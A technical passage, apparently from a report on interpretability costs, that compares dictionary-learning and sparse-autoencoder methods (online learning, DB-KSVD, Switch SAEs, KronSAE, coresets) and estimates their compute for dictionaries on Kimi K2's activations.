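This is the negative of the decoder gradient for latent j, up to a constant factor. An SAE computes the same sum over only the current batch. It subtracts the whole reconstruction from each activation, so it accounts for the other latents without needing the off-diagonal entries of A.

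The two methods differ in how much past data they use and how they set the step size. The online method computes the gradient over all past tokens at the current dictionary. Adam averages gradients from recent batches, each computed at the dictionary in use when that batch was processed. The online method divides latent j's gradient by $A_{jj}$, the latent's total squared strength so far, while Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient.

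This affects how far rare latents move in each update. Suppose one of two otherwise similar latents is active 100 times less often. Under plain gradient descent, it moves about 100 times less per batch. The online method divides its gradient by $A_{jj}$, and both are 100 times smaller, so it moves as far as the other latent. Under Adam, if noise dominates the gradients, the square root in the denominator is only 10 times smaller, so the rare latent moves about 10 times less. Adam therefore corrects for about half of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Using $A_{jj}$ to set the step size would correct for all of it and require storing only one extra number per latent, but it would also amplify the noise in rare latents' gradients.

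Mairal and colleagues show that, if the codes didn't depend on the dictionary and the latents' lengths were unconstrained, their method would be second-order gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the full A. Adam discards most of the information in A to save memory. Its two running averages for the decoder take up as much memory as two dictionaries, while A and B together take up as much as 19 dictionaries for the basic target and 147 for the wide one. Well-tuned gradient descent matched the online algorithm on image patches, so the discarded information may not matter much. Unlike the online algorithm, an SAE also has to learn an encoder, which Mairal and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't cover.

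### Using a fraction of each activation

The online algorithm still reads every coordinate of every data vector, which is slow when the vectors are very long. In *Stochastic Subsampling for Factorizing Huge Matrices*, Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2017) worked with brain scans of 200,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). At each step, their algorithm picks a random subset of the coordinates (one in r, where r is the reduction factor), estimates the codes from them, and updates only the matching rows of the dictionary. It averages the estimates for each scan over repeated visits with different subsets to reduce the subsampling error. Mensch and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, as the full algorithm does.

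The table gives the time each algorithm took to come within 1% of its final error on held-out data.

| Data | Coordinates | Dictionary elements | Full vectors | Subsampled | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 2 GB | 60,000 | 70 | 6 min | 28 s | 11.8 |
| Brain scans, 2 TB | 200,000 | 70 | 3 h 50 min | 17 min | 13.3 |
| Hyperspectral image patches | 60,000 | 256 | 1 h 16 min | 11 min | 6.8 |
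| The same, all values non-negative | 60,000 | 256 | 2 h 30 min | 43 min | 3.4 |

An earlier version of the method, in *Dictionary Learning for Massive Matrix Factorization* (2016), gave a similar gain on brain scans, cutting runs of about 30 and 100 hours to 3 and 10 with r = 12. The speedup is smaller at higher precision, and was only 3.4 times when the target was to come within 0.01% on the largest data set. The brain-scan experiments used sparse dictionaries with dense codes, the reverse of an SAE, so the hyperspectral results are the closer comparison.

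Even those results probably don't carry over to language models. The method relies on long, redundant vectors and few dictionary elements. The largest brain data set has about 2,900 coordinates per element, whereas the basic target has 18 latents per coordinate. Mensch and colleagues estimate that subsampling stops helping once r reaches about $d/k^2$, because finding the codes then takes most of the time. For Kimi K2 at k = 100, $d/k^2$ is 0.7, so by this rule subsampling wouldn't help.

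A faster way of finding codes would relax that rule, but interference between latents would remain. Suppose 100 latents are active at strength 1 and the latents point in random directions. If the encoder uses all 7,168 coordinates, an active latent scores about 1, and the highest score among the basic target's inactive latents is about 0.5. If it uses one coordinate in 12, the highest inactive score rises to about 1.8, so the encoder would pick many wrong latents.

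Subsampling only the dictionary update would avoid this problem, and Mensch and colleagues found that this alone gave much of their speedup. But the update already takes little arithmetic in a sparse SAE, so updating fewer rows would mainly reduce the optimiser's memory traffic, which larger batches also do.

### Double-batch K-SVD

In 2025, Valentin and colleagues at Stanford and Waymo returned to K-SVD with a version called DB-KSVD, named after two kinds of batching. They revised their paper in April 2026.

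Outer batching limits each round to 65,536 activations instead of using the whole data set. This proved useful even when all the data fitted in memory, because many rounds on small batches improved the dictionary more than a few rounds on large ones in the same time.

Inner batching makes the latent updates partly parallel. With 128 processor threads, the program picks 128 latents at random and updates them at the same time, each from the latest dictionary and codes. It then shares the results between threads before updating the next 128. A dictionary of 4,096 latents takes 32 steps instead of 4,096. This isn't equivalent to the original algorithm, but convergence slowed very little, unlike in the fully parallel version from 2006.

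The remaining changes reduce the arithmetic. Matching pursuit with a Gram matrix finds the codes. For the update, K-SVD needs only the first piece of the SVD, and $u_1$ is also the leading eigenvector of the d-by-d matrix $E_jE_j^\top$. The Lanczos algorithm finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix, at a cost that doesn't depend on the number of tokens once the matrix exists. (The benchmark runs used the closely related Arnoldi method.) For a batch of $n_b$ activations, the total work is of order

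$$dm(m+n_b)+d^2(kn_b+m).$$

The first term covers the Gram matrix and the initial scores, and the second covers the updates. Valentin and colleagues simplify the total to $d^3$ by assuming that $m$ and $n_b$ are fixed multiples of $d$. That assumption suits their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, which have expansion factors of about 2 and 7, but not the wide target, which has an expansion factor of 146.

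### What the 10,000-fold speedup compares

The table shows the time per batch on a 128-thread machine without a GPU. The baseline is a direct implementation of the original K-SVD, and its times are extrapolated from smaller problems.

| Latents | k | Original K-SVD, estimated | DB-KSVD | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 65,000 s | 5.5 s | 11,900 |
| 4,096 | 40 | 100,000 s | 10.9 s | 9,200 |
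| 4,096 | 80 | 160,000 s | 338 s | 470 |
| 16,384 | 20 | 74,000 s | 17.1 s | 4,300 |
| 16,384 | 40 | 130,000 s | 21.5 s | 6,000 |
| 16,384 | 80 | 260,000 s | 42.0 s | 6,200 |

The 30-day estimate for the original algorithm assumes 40 batches at 65,000 seconds each. At the measured speed, DB-KSVD would finish 40 batches in under four minutes, but Valentin and colleagues report eight minutes for the full run, so the overall speedup is about 5,400 times. The third row is so much worse because each latent is active on more tokens when k is large and m is small, which widens $E_j$. Adding a small GPU slowed these batches down, but it made batches of about a million activations up to ten times faster.

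The 10,000-fold speedup is over a naive implementation of K-SVD, according to the authors' summary for the Stanford AI Lab blog. It is not a speedup over SAEs, and the paper gives no SAE training time. By the 12dmT formula, training an SAE with 4,096 latents on the same 2.6 million activations takes 3×10¹⁴ FLOPs, or less than a second on one H800 at 40% utilisation. DB-KSVD needs about twice as many FLOPs by its own complexity formula, counting two per multiply-add.

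In practice an SAE would train on more data than DB-KSVD. In eight minutes, the same GPU could do the arithmetic to train an SAE on 1.7 billion tokens. Loading the activations would be the bottleneck, but even at 1 GiB per second the SAE could train on 56 million tokens in that time, 21 times as many as DB-KSVD used. DB-KSVD would therefore have to learn more from each token to need less GPU time than an SAE. Its reconstruction error stopped improving noticeably after about 1.3 million activations, which suggests that it might, but Valentin and colleagues leave the comparison with SAEs to future work.

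### A million latents at Kimi K2's width

DB-KSVD needs larger batches to scale to the wide target. Each update fits a latent using only the current batch, with no equivalent of A and B to retain information from earlier ones. In the Gemma run with 4,096 latents and k = 20, each latent was active on an average of 320 tokens per batch. With a million latents and k = 100, a batch of 65,536 tokens would give each latent about six, far too few to fit a direction with 7,168 coordinates. A batch of 1,048,576 tokens would give each latent 100.

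One batch of that size would take about 4.3×10¹⁶ FLOPs, mostly for the following.

- **Gram matrix:** 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOPs.
- **Initial scores:** 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOPs.
- **Matrices for the updates:** 1.1×10¹⁶ FLOPs.

Per token, this is 45% of the compute for a dense SAE step but 2.7 times the compute for a fully sparse one. Training all 183 dictionaries on 16 billion tokens would take 1.2×10²³ FLOPs, or 3.9% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute, compared with 9% for dense SAEs and 1.5% for fully sparse ones. On GPUs at 40% utilisation, the DB-KSVD runs would cost about $165,000. On the 128-thread machine, a single dictionary would take about seven years at the speed of the fastest Gemma run.

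Memory would again be the main obstacle. The Gemma runs needed about 80 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the buffers where each thread stores its $E_j$. For a wide dictionary, the buffers, the Gram matrix and the scores would each take around 4 terabytes, and together they would fill about 150 H100s. The program could shrink the buffers and compute the scores in blocks, but matching pursuit needs the whole Gram matrix to run quickly.

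If far fewer tokens were enough, the compute would fall accordingly. In the 4,096-latent run at k = 20, each latent fired an average of 12,800 times during training. A million latents would reach that average in 134 million tokens, and the wide target would then take 0.03% of pretraining compute. An SAE trained on equally few tokens would take even less, so the saving would favor DB-KSVD only if its dictionaries were better than the SAE's after that many tokens.

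### Do matching scores mean that both methods are near the limit?

Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries on six metrics from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 latents, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU SAE on everything except automated interpretability and one setting of sparse probing. Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, and sparse probing tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept. DB-KSVD was competitive with the newer SAEs on every metric but automated interpretability. With 16,384 latents, it also showed much less feature absorption than almost all the SAEs.

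They suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible result for a problem of this size. If so, more thorough optimisation would improve the results little, and the cheapest method would be the one to use.

The similar scores don't show that no better solution can be found. Both methods use sparse sums of directions and compute the codes with a quick approximation, so they could share the same shortcomings. Mairal and colleagues also found that runs from different starting dictionaries ended with nearly the same error, even though the problem has many stationary points, so similar scores are common in dictionary learning. SAEBench may also give similar scores to a good dictionary and a somewhat better one.

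The scores did differ on image activations from the vision model DINOv2-S. At k = 32, DB-KSVD explained 87.5% of the variance, compared with 81.2% for a TopK SAE, but the SAE scored higher on sparse probing, at 91.5% compared with 85.1%. Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit to code the activations for both dictionaries, so the difference comes from the dictionaries, not the SAE's encoder. Part of DB-KSVD's lead in variance may come from allowing negative strengths, which made up about half of its coefficients on these models and about 5% of the SAE's. As in the earlier example with three latents, a code with a negative strength can reconstruct an activation perfectly while using the wrong latent.

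Synthetic data allows a more direct test because the true dictionary is known. In the smaller experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, an alternating method came much closer to the true strengths than most SAEs did, so those SAEs were far from the limit. At 5,000 latents, about as many as in DB-KSVD's smaller dictionaries, neither method worked. Two methods can therefore also give similar results because both have failed.

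## Dictionaries with built-in structure

Scoring one activation against a wide-target dictionary takes a multiplication and an addition for each of 7.5 billion encoder weights, and a better dictionary update doesn't reduce this work. Building the million latents from a smaller set of shared parts could reduce it, because the program would store and multiply by the parts instead of the full encoder matrix, but the latents could no longer point in arbitrary directions.

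Signal processing researchers developed structured dictionaries mainly to handle larger images. According to *Trainlets* (Sulam, Ophir and colleagues, 2016), most image restoration methods of the time worked on patches of 7 by 7 to 11 by 11 pixels, because learning a dictionary for anything larger took too long. Fixed transforms such as wavelets, which describe an image as short ripples at many scales and positions, had fast algorithms and worked at any size, but they couldn't adapt to the data.

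### Sparse latents over a fixed base

Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, combined the two approaches. They noticed that K-SVD dictionaries trained on image patches looked very regular, although nothing in the algorithm required it, and guessed that each latent was itself a sparse combination of simpler patterns. Their dictionary is a product,

$$D=\Phi A,$$

where Φ is a fixed base with a fast algorithm and A is a learned matrix with only p nonzero entries per column. The learned part has pm numbers instead of dm. To score an activation, the program applies the base once and then does p multiplications per latent instead of d.

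The structure has to be imposed during training. Rubinstein and colleagues report that approximating each latent of a finished dictionary with a few base patterns gives poor results, because the latents may not suit the base. They modified K-SVD so that every update produces a latent that combines only a few base patterns.

Sulam and colleagues extended the method to larger patches by using an online training algorithm and wavelets cropped to fit a small image. In their main comparison, each of about 6,100 latents for 32-by-32 patches had 250 nonzero entries, about a quarter of the 1,024 that a dense latent needs. Two passes over 10 million patches took about two days, compared with 4.6 days for the online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues with a dense dictionary. The structured dictionary was also slightly more accurate.

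A smaller experiment on a single photograph measured how many nonzero entries each latent needs for a structured dictionary to match a dense one. Latents needed about 36 of 144 entries for small patches, 40 of 400 for medium ones and 20 of 1,024 for large ones. If the number really doesn't grow with dimension, latents for activations 7,168 wide would need only a small fraction of their entries to be nonzero. However, the dense dictionary probably had too little data at the largest size, which would make the structured one look better.

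### Separable dictionaries

*Separable Dictionary Learning* (Hawe, Seibert and Kleinsteuber, 2013) uses the fact that an image is a grid. Each latent is a vertical pattern multiplied by a horizontal one. For example, the vertical pattern (1, 2) and the horizontal pattern (3, 0, 1) give a grid with rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). Every vertical pattern is paired with every horizontal one, so the dictionary is the Kronecker product of two smaller ones. If the grid is $d_1$ by $d_2$ and there are $m_1$ vertical and $m_2$ horizontal patterns, then $d_1m_1+d_2m_2$ numbers define $m_1m_2$ latents.

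For 64-by-64 face images, they learned 128 patterns in each direction. These combine into 16,384 latents and take 16,384 numbers to store, or one per latent, compared with 4,096 per latent in a dense dictionary. Scoring an image takes about 43 times less arithmetic than with a dense dictionary of the same size.

The separable dictionary lost little quality on 8-by-8 patches. At moderate noise on one standard photograph, it restored the image to 32.11 decibels, compared with 32.31 for an unstructured dictionary (higher is better). The restriction matters more on larger images. Sulam and colleagues found that a separable dictionary had difficulty with aligned faces and was about 1 decibel worse than their own method on a more varied set. *Efficient and Parallel Separable Dictionary Learning* (2020) lists several later algorithms for separable dictionaries, including versions of K-SVD, the method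 of optimal directions and online learning.

### Products of sparse matrices

In *Flexible Multi-layer Sparse Approximations of Matrices and Applications*, Le Magoarou and Gribonval (2015) drop the fixed base. They write a matrix as a product of several sparse matrices, which they call a FAµST, and learn every factor. The number of parameters is the total number of nonzero entries in the factors.

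Many fast transforms are products of matrices that are mostly zeros. The 32-by-32 Hadamard matrix, whose 1,024 entries are equal in size but differ in sign, is the product of five matrices with 64 nonzero entries each, or 320 in total. Factored the same way, the 1,024-by-1,024 version has 20,480 nonzero entries instead of about a million. The algorithm found exact factorisations up to that size in at most ten minutes.

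Their largest practical test used a brain-imaging matrix that predicts the readings of 204 sensors from activity at 8,193 places in the brain. The factorised versions needed 6 to 25 times fewer FLOPs than the original. With the versions that needed 6 to 11 times fewer, orthogonal matching pursuit located two active sources almost as well as with the original matrix.

The experiments on learned dictionaries were much smaller, with 128 to 512 latents on 8-by-8 patches. The factorised dictionaries removed strong noise better than dense ones, probably because they had fewer parameters and so overfit less, but they did worse on lightly corrupted images with a lot of texture. The method trains a dense dictionary with K-SVD and then factorises it, so the result is faster to use but takes longer to train than the dense dictionary alone.

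### Trees

A tree-structured dictionary restricts the codes instead of the latents. In *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011), a latent can be active only if all its ancestors in a tree are active. On 16-by-16 image patches, coarse patterns were near the root and sharper variants of them were further out. The tree helped to reconstruct very noisy patches.

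The dictionary still has dm numbers, and their algorithm still scores every latent. A program could save work by scoring all the parents first, then only the children of active parents. Suppose a million latents form 1,024 branches, each with one parent and 1,023 children. If the 100 active latents fall in ten branches, the program scores about 11,000 latents, a 93-fold saving. If they fall in 100 different branches, the saving is only tenfold. If the program wrongly treated a parent as inactive, it would also miss any active children in that branch.

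The table summarises the historical forms. The arithmetic saving for separable dictionaries is a calculation from the sizes that Hawe and colleagues used.

| Form | Numbers to learn | Largest learned dictionary | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | $dm$ | – | – |
| Double sparsity, with trainlets | $pm$ | About 10,000 latents, 64-by-64 patches | 2.3 times faster training on 32-by-32 patches |
| Separable | $d_1m_1+d_2m_2$ | 16,384 latents, 64-by-64 images | 43 times less arithmetic per image |
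| Product of sparse matrices | Total nonzero entries | 512 latents, 8-by-8 patches | 6 to 25 times fewer FLOPs on the brain-imaging matrix |
| Tree | $dm$ | 151 latents, 16-by-16 patches | None |

### Activations have no pixels

Most of these savings depend on properties of images. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, rows and columns have spatial meaning, and wavelets were already available. The residual stream has nothing comparable because its coordinates have no natural order.

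A separable dictionary for Kimi K2 can arrange the model's 7,168 coordinates in a 64-by-112 grid. With 1,024 patterns along each side, about 180,000 numbers define a million latents, and scoring them takes 100 times less arithmetic than with an unstructured dictionary of the same size. But the closest separable latent to a random direction captures only about 5% of that direction's squared length.

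The latents would also overlap more. Hawe and colleagues prove that the largest overlap between any two latents in a separable dictionary equals the largest overlap within either of its two factors. If one factor has 1,024 patterns in 64 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 0.12, ten times the minimum for an unrestricted dictionary of the same size. The recovery guarantee quoted at the start would cover at most 4 active latents instead of 42.

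Double sparsity is less restrictive. Keeping the largest tenth of a random direction's coordinates captures about 44% of its squared length, whatever the base, and a base that suited the latents would do better. Image dictionaries needed a base with a fast algorithm because they had only a few times as many latents as pixels, so a slow base would have cancelled the saving. A wide dictionary has 146 times as many latents as dimensions, so even a dense 7,168-by-7,168 base would add less than 1% of the original scoring arithmetic. The program could therefore learn the base along with everything else. With 717 nonzero entries per latent, scoring would take about a ninth of the arithmetic.

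The brain-imaging result is mildly encouraging, because neither the sensors nor the sources lay on a regular grid. However, nearby sources presumably produce similar readings, which makes that matrix easy to compress. Latents for related concepts also resemble each other, but it is unclear whether they are similar enough for a dictionary to compress as well. GPUs are also slow at multiplying by irregular sparse matrices, so a ninefold cut in arithmetic might save little or no time.

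Before its final projection, the attention output has some structure, because each head fills its own block of coordinates. A latent that involved only four of Kimi K2's 64 heads would need 512 numbers instead of 8,192. The coordinates within each head are still arbitrary, so a separable dictionary would have no advantage there.

A low-rank encoder compresses each activation to r numbers and computes all the scores from those, which takes r(d + m) weights and no sparse matrices. With r = 717, scoring takes a tenth as much arithmetic. But this causes the same interference as reading only a tenth of the coordinates, unless the activations mostly lie in a few hundred directions. On the brain-imaging matrix, Le Magoarou and Gribonval found that low-rank approximations were much less accurate than sparse products for the same amount of arithmetic.

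### Switch SAEs

An SAE can also save computation by scoring fewer latents, rather than by reducing the computation needed to score each one. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) did this in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* by borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models. A Switch SAE divides its latents among N small SAEs, called experts. A router, which has one vector per expert, picks a single expert to process each activation, so the latents in the other experts don't need to be scored.

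1. The router takes the inner product of the activation with each expert's vector and converts the results into probabilities.
2. The most probable expert codes and reconstructs the activation as an ordinary TopK SAE would.
3. The program multiplies the reconstruction by that expert's probability, so that the error also produces a gradient for the router.

An extra term in the loss encourages the router to use all experts equally. The Switch SAE has about as many weights as an ordinary SAE of the same width, but uses only one Nth of them on each token:

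$$\text{FLOPs per token}\approx 6\left(dN+\frac{2dm}{N}\right).$$

The dN term is the router, which made up at most 0.3% of the weights in their experiments.

The SAEs were trained on residual stream activations from 820 million tokens at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. With k = 32 and the same compute, Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs, and they often reached the same error with about a tenth of the compute. With the same number of weights they did worse, so they need more latents to match a TopK SAE. This gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. Adding experts saved more compute but required more latents for the same error.

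Part of the reason is that latents in different experts can't be active together. Suppose one expert has a latent for French text and another has one for legal contracts. A French contract goes to only one of them, so at least one expert needs a copy of the other's latent. Mudide and colleagues looked for such copies by counting latents that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent. TopK SAEs had essentially none, while in Switch SAEs typically 5% to 10% of latents did. They conclude that duplication reduces a dictionary's capacity by up to 10%, and note that it might complicate circuit analysis, since one concept could appear as several latents.

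A Switch SAE could have a shared expert, as Kimi K2 does, to hold common latents once instead of once per expert. With 64 experts of equal size, adding a shared one would roughly double the scoring work, but this would still be about 30 times less work than scoring every latent.

The results were weaker outside the residual stream. Using eight experts instead of a TopK SAE with the same number of latents raised the reconstruction error at layer 8 from 1.1% to 1.3% on the residual stream, but from 15.4% to 19.7% on the attention output and from 21.8% to 26.7% on the MLP output. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the error rose from 3.9% to 4.5%.

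Two thirds of the wide target's dictionaries describe attention and MLP outputs. If the tenfold saving held only on the residual stream, using Switch SAEs there and ordinary ones elsewhere would reduce the wide target's compute from 1.5% of pretraining to about 1.0%. If the saving held everywhere, using Switch SAEs throughout would reduce it to 0.15%. Both figures are extrapolations from a model of width 768 to one of width 7,168.

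### KronSAE

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a separable dictionary only to the encoder. The decoder still has an unconstrained direction for each latent, so the latents don't have to fit a grid.

KronSAE divides its latents into h groups called heads. Each head computes m "base" scores and n "extension" scores from the activation, and every pair of one base and one extension defines a latent. (Here m is the paper's own symbol, not the number of latents.) The total number of latents is therefore

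$$F=hmn,\qquad\text{from only } h(m+n)\text{ projections}.$$

A latent's strength is $\sqrt{uv}$ if its base score u and extension score v are both positive, and zero otherwise. TopK then keeps the strongest latents across all heads. For example, a head with base scores 4 and −1 and extension scores 1, 9 and −2 uses five projections to produce six latents. The base score of 4 gives latents with strengths of 2, 6 and 0, and the base score of −1 gives three latents with a strength of 0.

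Larger heads need fewer projections per latent. With m = n = 4, each head produces 16 latents from 8 projections, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs 8,192 projections instead of 16,384. With m = n = 32, each head produces 1,024 latents from 64 projections, so the same dictionary needs 1,024 projections, a 16-fold reduction.

Kurochkin and colleagues cut encoder FLOPs by more than 40% on the residual streams of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B while losing less than 1% of explained variance. TopK SAEs explained 81% to 85% of the variance in one of their comparisons, so losing one percentage point would increase the reconstruction error by 5% to 7%. Kurochkin and colleagues also say that KronSAE is on par with TopK at m = 1, but this setting saves no encoder computation because n latents then need n + 1 projections.

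Most of these runs used 250 million tokens and at most 65,536 latents, a sixteenth of the wide target. A 40% reduction would lower the compute for the wide target from 1.5% to 0.9% of pretraining compute, and setting m = n = 4 would lower it to 0.7%.

The 16-fold saving is less plausible because large heads create false latents. Suppose two latents in one head are active, with different bases and different extensions. Both base scores and both extension scores are positive, so the other two pairings also become active. TopK can't reliably remove these false latents, because the product of their strengths equals the product of the two true strengths. At least one false latent is therefore at least as strong as the weaker true one.

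How often this happens depends on the number of heads. If 100 active latents fall at random among the 65,536 heads of a wide dictionary with m = n = 4, there is a 7% chance that at least two share a head. With m = n = 32 there are only 1,024 heads, and about five pairs share one per token on average. Real collisions would be more frequent, because Kurochkin and colleagues found that correlated latents tend to end up in the same head. At the extreme, a single head with 1,024 bases and 1,024 extensions closely resembles the product keys described earlier. It would save a factor of 512, but nearly every pair of active latents would produce false latents.

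The same mechanism helps when the pairings are meaningful. In one trained head, a base score responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual concepts. Pairing it with an extension that responded to directions and regions produced a latent for directional terms alone. On Gemma-2-2B, KronSAEs generally showed less feature absorption than TopK SAEs, and descriptions written by a language model predicted their latents' activity more accurately. Kurochkin and colleagues present these as the main results and the saving in compute as a side benefit.

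An eight-expert Switch SAE with a KronSAE encoder in each expert matched the plain Switch SAE in most configurations. With m = n = 4, the combination would score a million latents with one-sixteenth of the arithmetic of a standard SAE encoder.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to improve the latents, not to save compute. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the later latents. In a version that Kurochkin and colleagues trained, the groups are the first 512 latents, the first 1,024, and so on up to all 16,384. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors for the six groups.

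The early latents therefore tend to capture broad concepts, and the later ones add detail. This division is meant to reduce feature absorption. Unlike the 2011 tree, the nesting doesn't require a general latent to be active before a specific one can be.

The encoder still scores every latent, so the wide target would still take 1.5% of pretraining compute. Computing six errors instead of one adds very little compute when the codes are sparse. After training, someone who needs only the broad latents can use the first group alone, which reduces the compute needed to encode an activation but not the compute needed for training.

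### What each form would save on the wide target

The table applies each form to the wide target, assuming fully sparse training steps. It counts arithmetic operations for a fixed number of latents and doesn't adjust for quality.

| Form | Encoder weights per dictionary | Reduction in arithmetic | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or Matryoshka SAE | 7.5 billion | 1 | 1.5% |
| KronSAE, m = n = 4 | 3.8 billion | 2 | 0.7% |
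| Sparse products, at the brain-imaging savings that worked well | 0.7–1.3 billion | 6–11 | 0.13–0.24% |
| Switch SAE, 8 experts | 7.5 billion | 8 | 0.18% |
| Double sparsity, 717 entries per latent | 0.8 billion | 9 | 0.16% |
| Low-rank encoder, r = 717 | 0.8 billion | 10 | 0.15% |
| Tree, 10 to 100 of 1,024 branches active | 7.5 billion | 10–90 | 0.016–0.14% |
| Switch SAE with KronSAE encoders, 8 experts | 3.8 billion | 16 | 0.09% |
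| Switch SAE, 64 experts | 7.5 billion | 62 | 0.02% |
| Separable dictionary | 180,000 | 100 | 0.015% |

The largest savings have the least evidence behind them. Only the Switch and KronSAE rows are based on experiments with language models, and those experiments used much smaller dictionaries. The separable dictionary saves the most, but it relies on an assumption about activations that is probably false.

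Training time would fall by less than the number of FLOPs. Mudide and colleagues calculate FLOPs from a formula and don't report training times. For a wide dictionary with 64 experts and a batch of 131,072 tokens, scoring on one H100-class GPU at 40% utilisation would fall from about 4.8 seconds to 0.08 seconds. The optimiser would still update every weight, which takes at least 0.045 seconds, so the two steps together would run about 39 times faster instead of 62. The speedup also requires a large batch. With 4,096 tokens, each expert would receive about 64, too few to keep the GPU busy while it reads the weights, and the optimiser would take most of the time.

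Switch SAEs make a dictionary easier to split across GPUs, although they don't reduce the memory needed for the weights. Each expert can sit on its own GPU, and an activation has to go only to the GPU that holds its expert. The table of scores also shrinks by a factor of N. For a million latents and a batch of 4,096 tokens, 64 experts would reduce it from 16 GiB to 0.25 GiB in 32-bit precision, which removes the need to recompute scores in blocks.

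## Learning a dictionary from fewer activations

Structured dictionaries reduce the work per token. Training compute is also proportional to T, the number of training tokens, so halving T would halve the compute for all three targets. Their token counts come from published suites or from a guess about how many times a latent must fire, and fewer tokens might be enough.

### A lower bound that grows with m²

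Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, derived a limit that applies to every dictionary learning method, however much computation it uses. They assume that a true dictionary exists and that each activation is a sum of k of its latents plus noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average squared length of the sum divided by that of the noise. The error is the squared distance between each learned latent and the true one, added up over all m latents. When T is large, the expected error in the worst case is at least about

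$$\frac{m^2}{1600\cdot\text{SNR}\cdot T}.$$

The number of tokens needed to reach a given total error therefore grows with m² and falls as the SNR rises. Valentin and colleagues conclude that a dictionary can't keep growing unless the data grows quadratically with it.

The proof starts from a list of dictionaries that are clearly different but produce similar activations. If one of them generated the data, a method with a small enough error could identify it. But each noisy activation carries only a little information about which dictionary produced it, so identifying the right one takes many activations.

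The bound requires Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. It also assumes that every set of k latents is equally likely and that strengths are independent with mean zero. Language models probably violate all of these assumptions, since some latents are far more common than others, related latents fire together, and SAE strengths are positive. Valentin and colleagues say the strengths must be Gaussian too, but only a second bound in the paper needs that. The second bound falls with the square of the SNR, and for Kimi K2 at k = 100 it applies only when the SNR is below about 0.45. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance and the rest is noise, the SNR is 4, so the second bound doesn't apply.

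The table compares m² with the number of tokens in actual and planned training runs.

| Dictionary | Latents | m² | Tokens | Tokens divided by m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-KSVD on Gemma-2-2B | 4,096 | 1.7×10⁷ | 2.6 million | 0.15 |
| Gemma Scope, narrowest | 16,384 | 2.7×10⁸ | 4 billion | 15 |
| Basic target | 131,072 | 1.7×10¹⁰ | 3 billion | 0.17 |
| Wide target | 1,048,576 | 1.1×10¹² | 16 billion | 0.015 |
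| GPT-4 dictionary | 16 million | 2.6×10¹⁴ | 40 billion | 0.00016 |
| Near-complete target | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 1 trillion | 0.000001 |

Larger dictionaries are not trained on quadratically more data. If the near-complete target matched the wide target's ratio, it would need about 15 quadrillion tokens and 25 million times the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2.

However, that would hold the total error fixed while the number of latents grew about a thousandfold, so each latent would have to be a thousand times more accurate. It makes more sense to hold the error per latent fixed. Each latent fires kT/m times on average. If the codes were already known, averaging over those firings would leave a squared error of about m/(SNR·T) per latent. Adding up m latents gives the m² in the bound. For a fixed error per latent, T has to grow only in proportion to m, as in the earlier cost estimates.

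By this estimate, noise is a minor obstacle. With an SNR of 4, the average squared error per latent would be 0.00025 even for the near-complete target, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the true latent. Finding the codes is harder, and the estimate assumes they are already known. Rare latents would also have larger errors, because the error is inversely proportional to how often a latent fires.

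Known guarantees that a method will succeed require far more data. Jung and colleagues cite a proof that a number of samples proportional to m³d is enough for the standard L1 approach with noisy data and more latents than dimensions. For the basic target, m³d is about a million times the number of tokens in Kimi K2's pretraining. A clustering method needs only about m² log m samples, but its guarantee holds only when dictionary elements overlap little and codes are extremely sparse. The gap between these guarantees and the lower bound is so wide that the number of tokens an SAE needs is an empirical question.

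### Coresets

One way to use less data is to train on a coreset, a small, carefully chosen weighted sample on which any dictionary has nearly the same total error as on the full data set. This should give nearly the same dictionary as training on the full data set.

Feigin, Feldman and Sochen, in *From High Definition Image to Low Space Optimization*, build a weighted sample by measuring how badly a crude dictionary reconstructs each item. They draw c items at random, with probabilities proportional to these errors, and give each drawn item a weight of 1/(cp), where p is its probability. Items with larger errors are therefore drawn more often but get smaller weights. Suppose four image patches have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 7. Their probabilities are 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%, and in a sample of two their weights are 5, 5, 5 and about 0.71. Any two draws then have a total weighted error of 10 under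 the crude dictionary, the same as the full set.

They tested this with K-SVD on synthetic data from a dictionary of 50 latents in 20 dimensions, replacing data sets of up to 500,000 items with a coreset of 5,000. With the same number of iterations, training was up to 100 times faster but the results were slightly worse, so they tripled the iterations on the coreset. The journal version, *Learning Big (Image) Data via Coresets for Dictionaries* (Feldman, Feigin and Sochen, 2013), reports speedups of up to 60 times with equal or better results. Cristian Rusu also shrank K-SVD's training set, using clustering to pick representative items and give each a weight.

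SAEs would gain much less than K-SVD from a smaller data set. K-SVD goes through its whole data set in every iteration, so a smaller set makes each iteration faster, whereas an SAE usually trains on each activation once. The language model would also have to compute every activation before the program could select which to keep.

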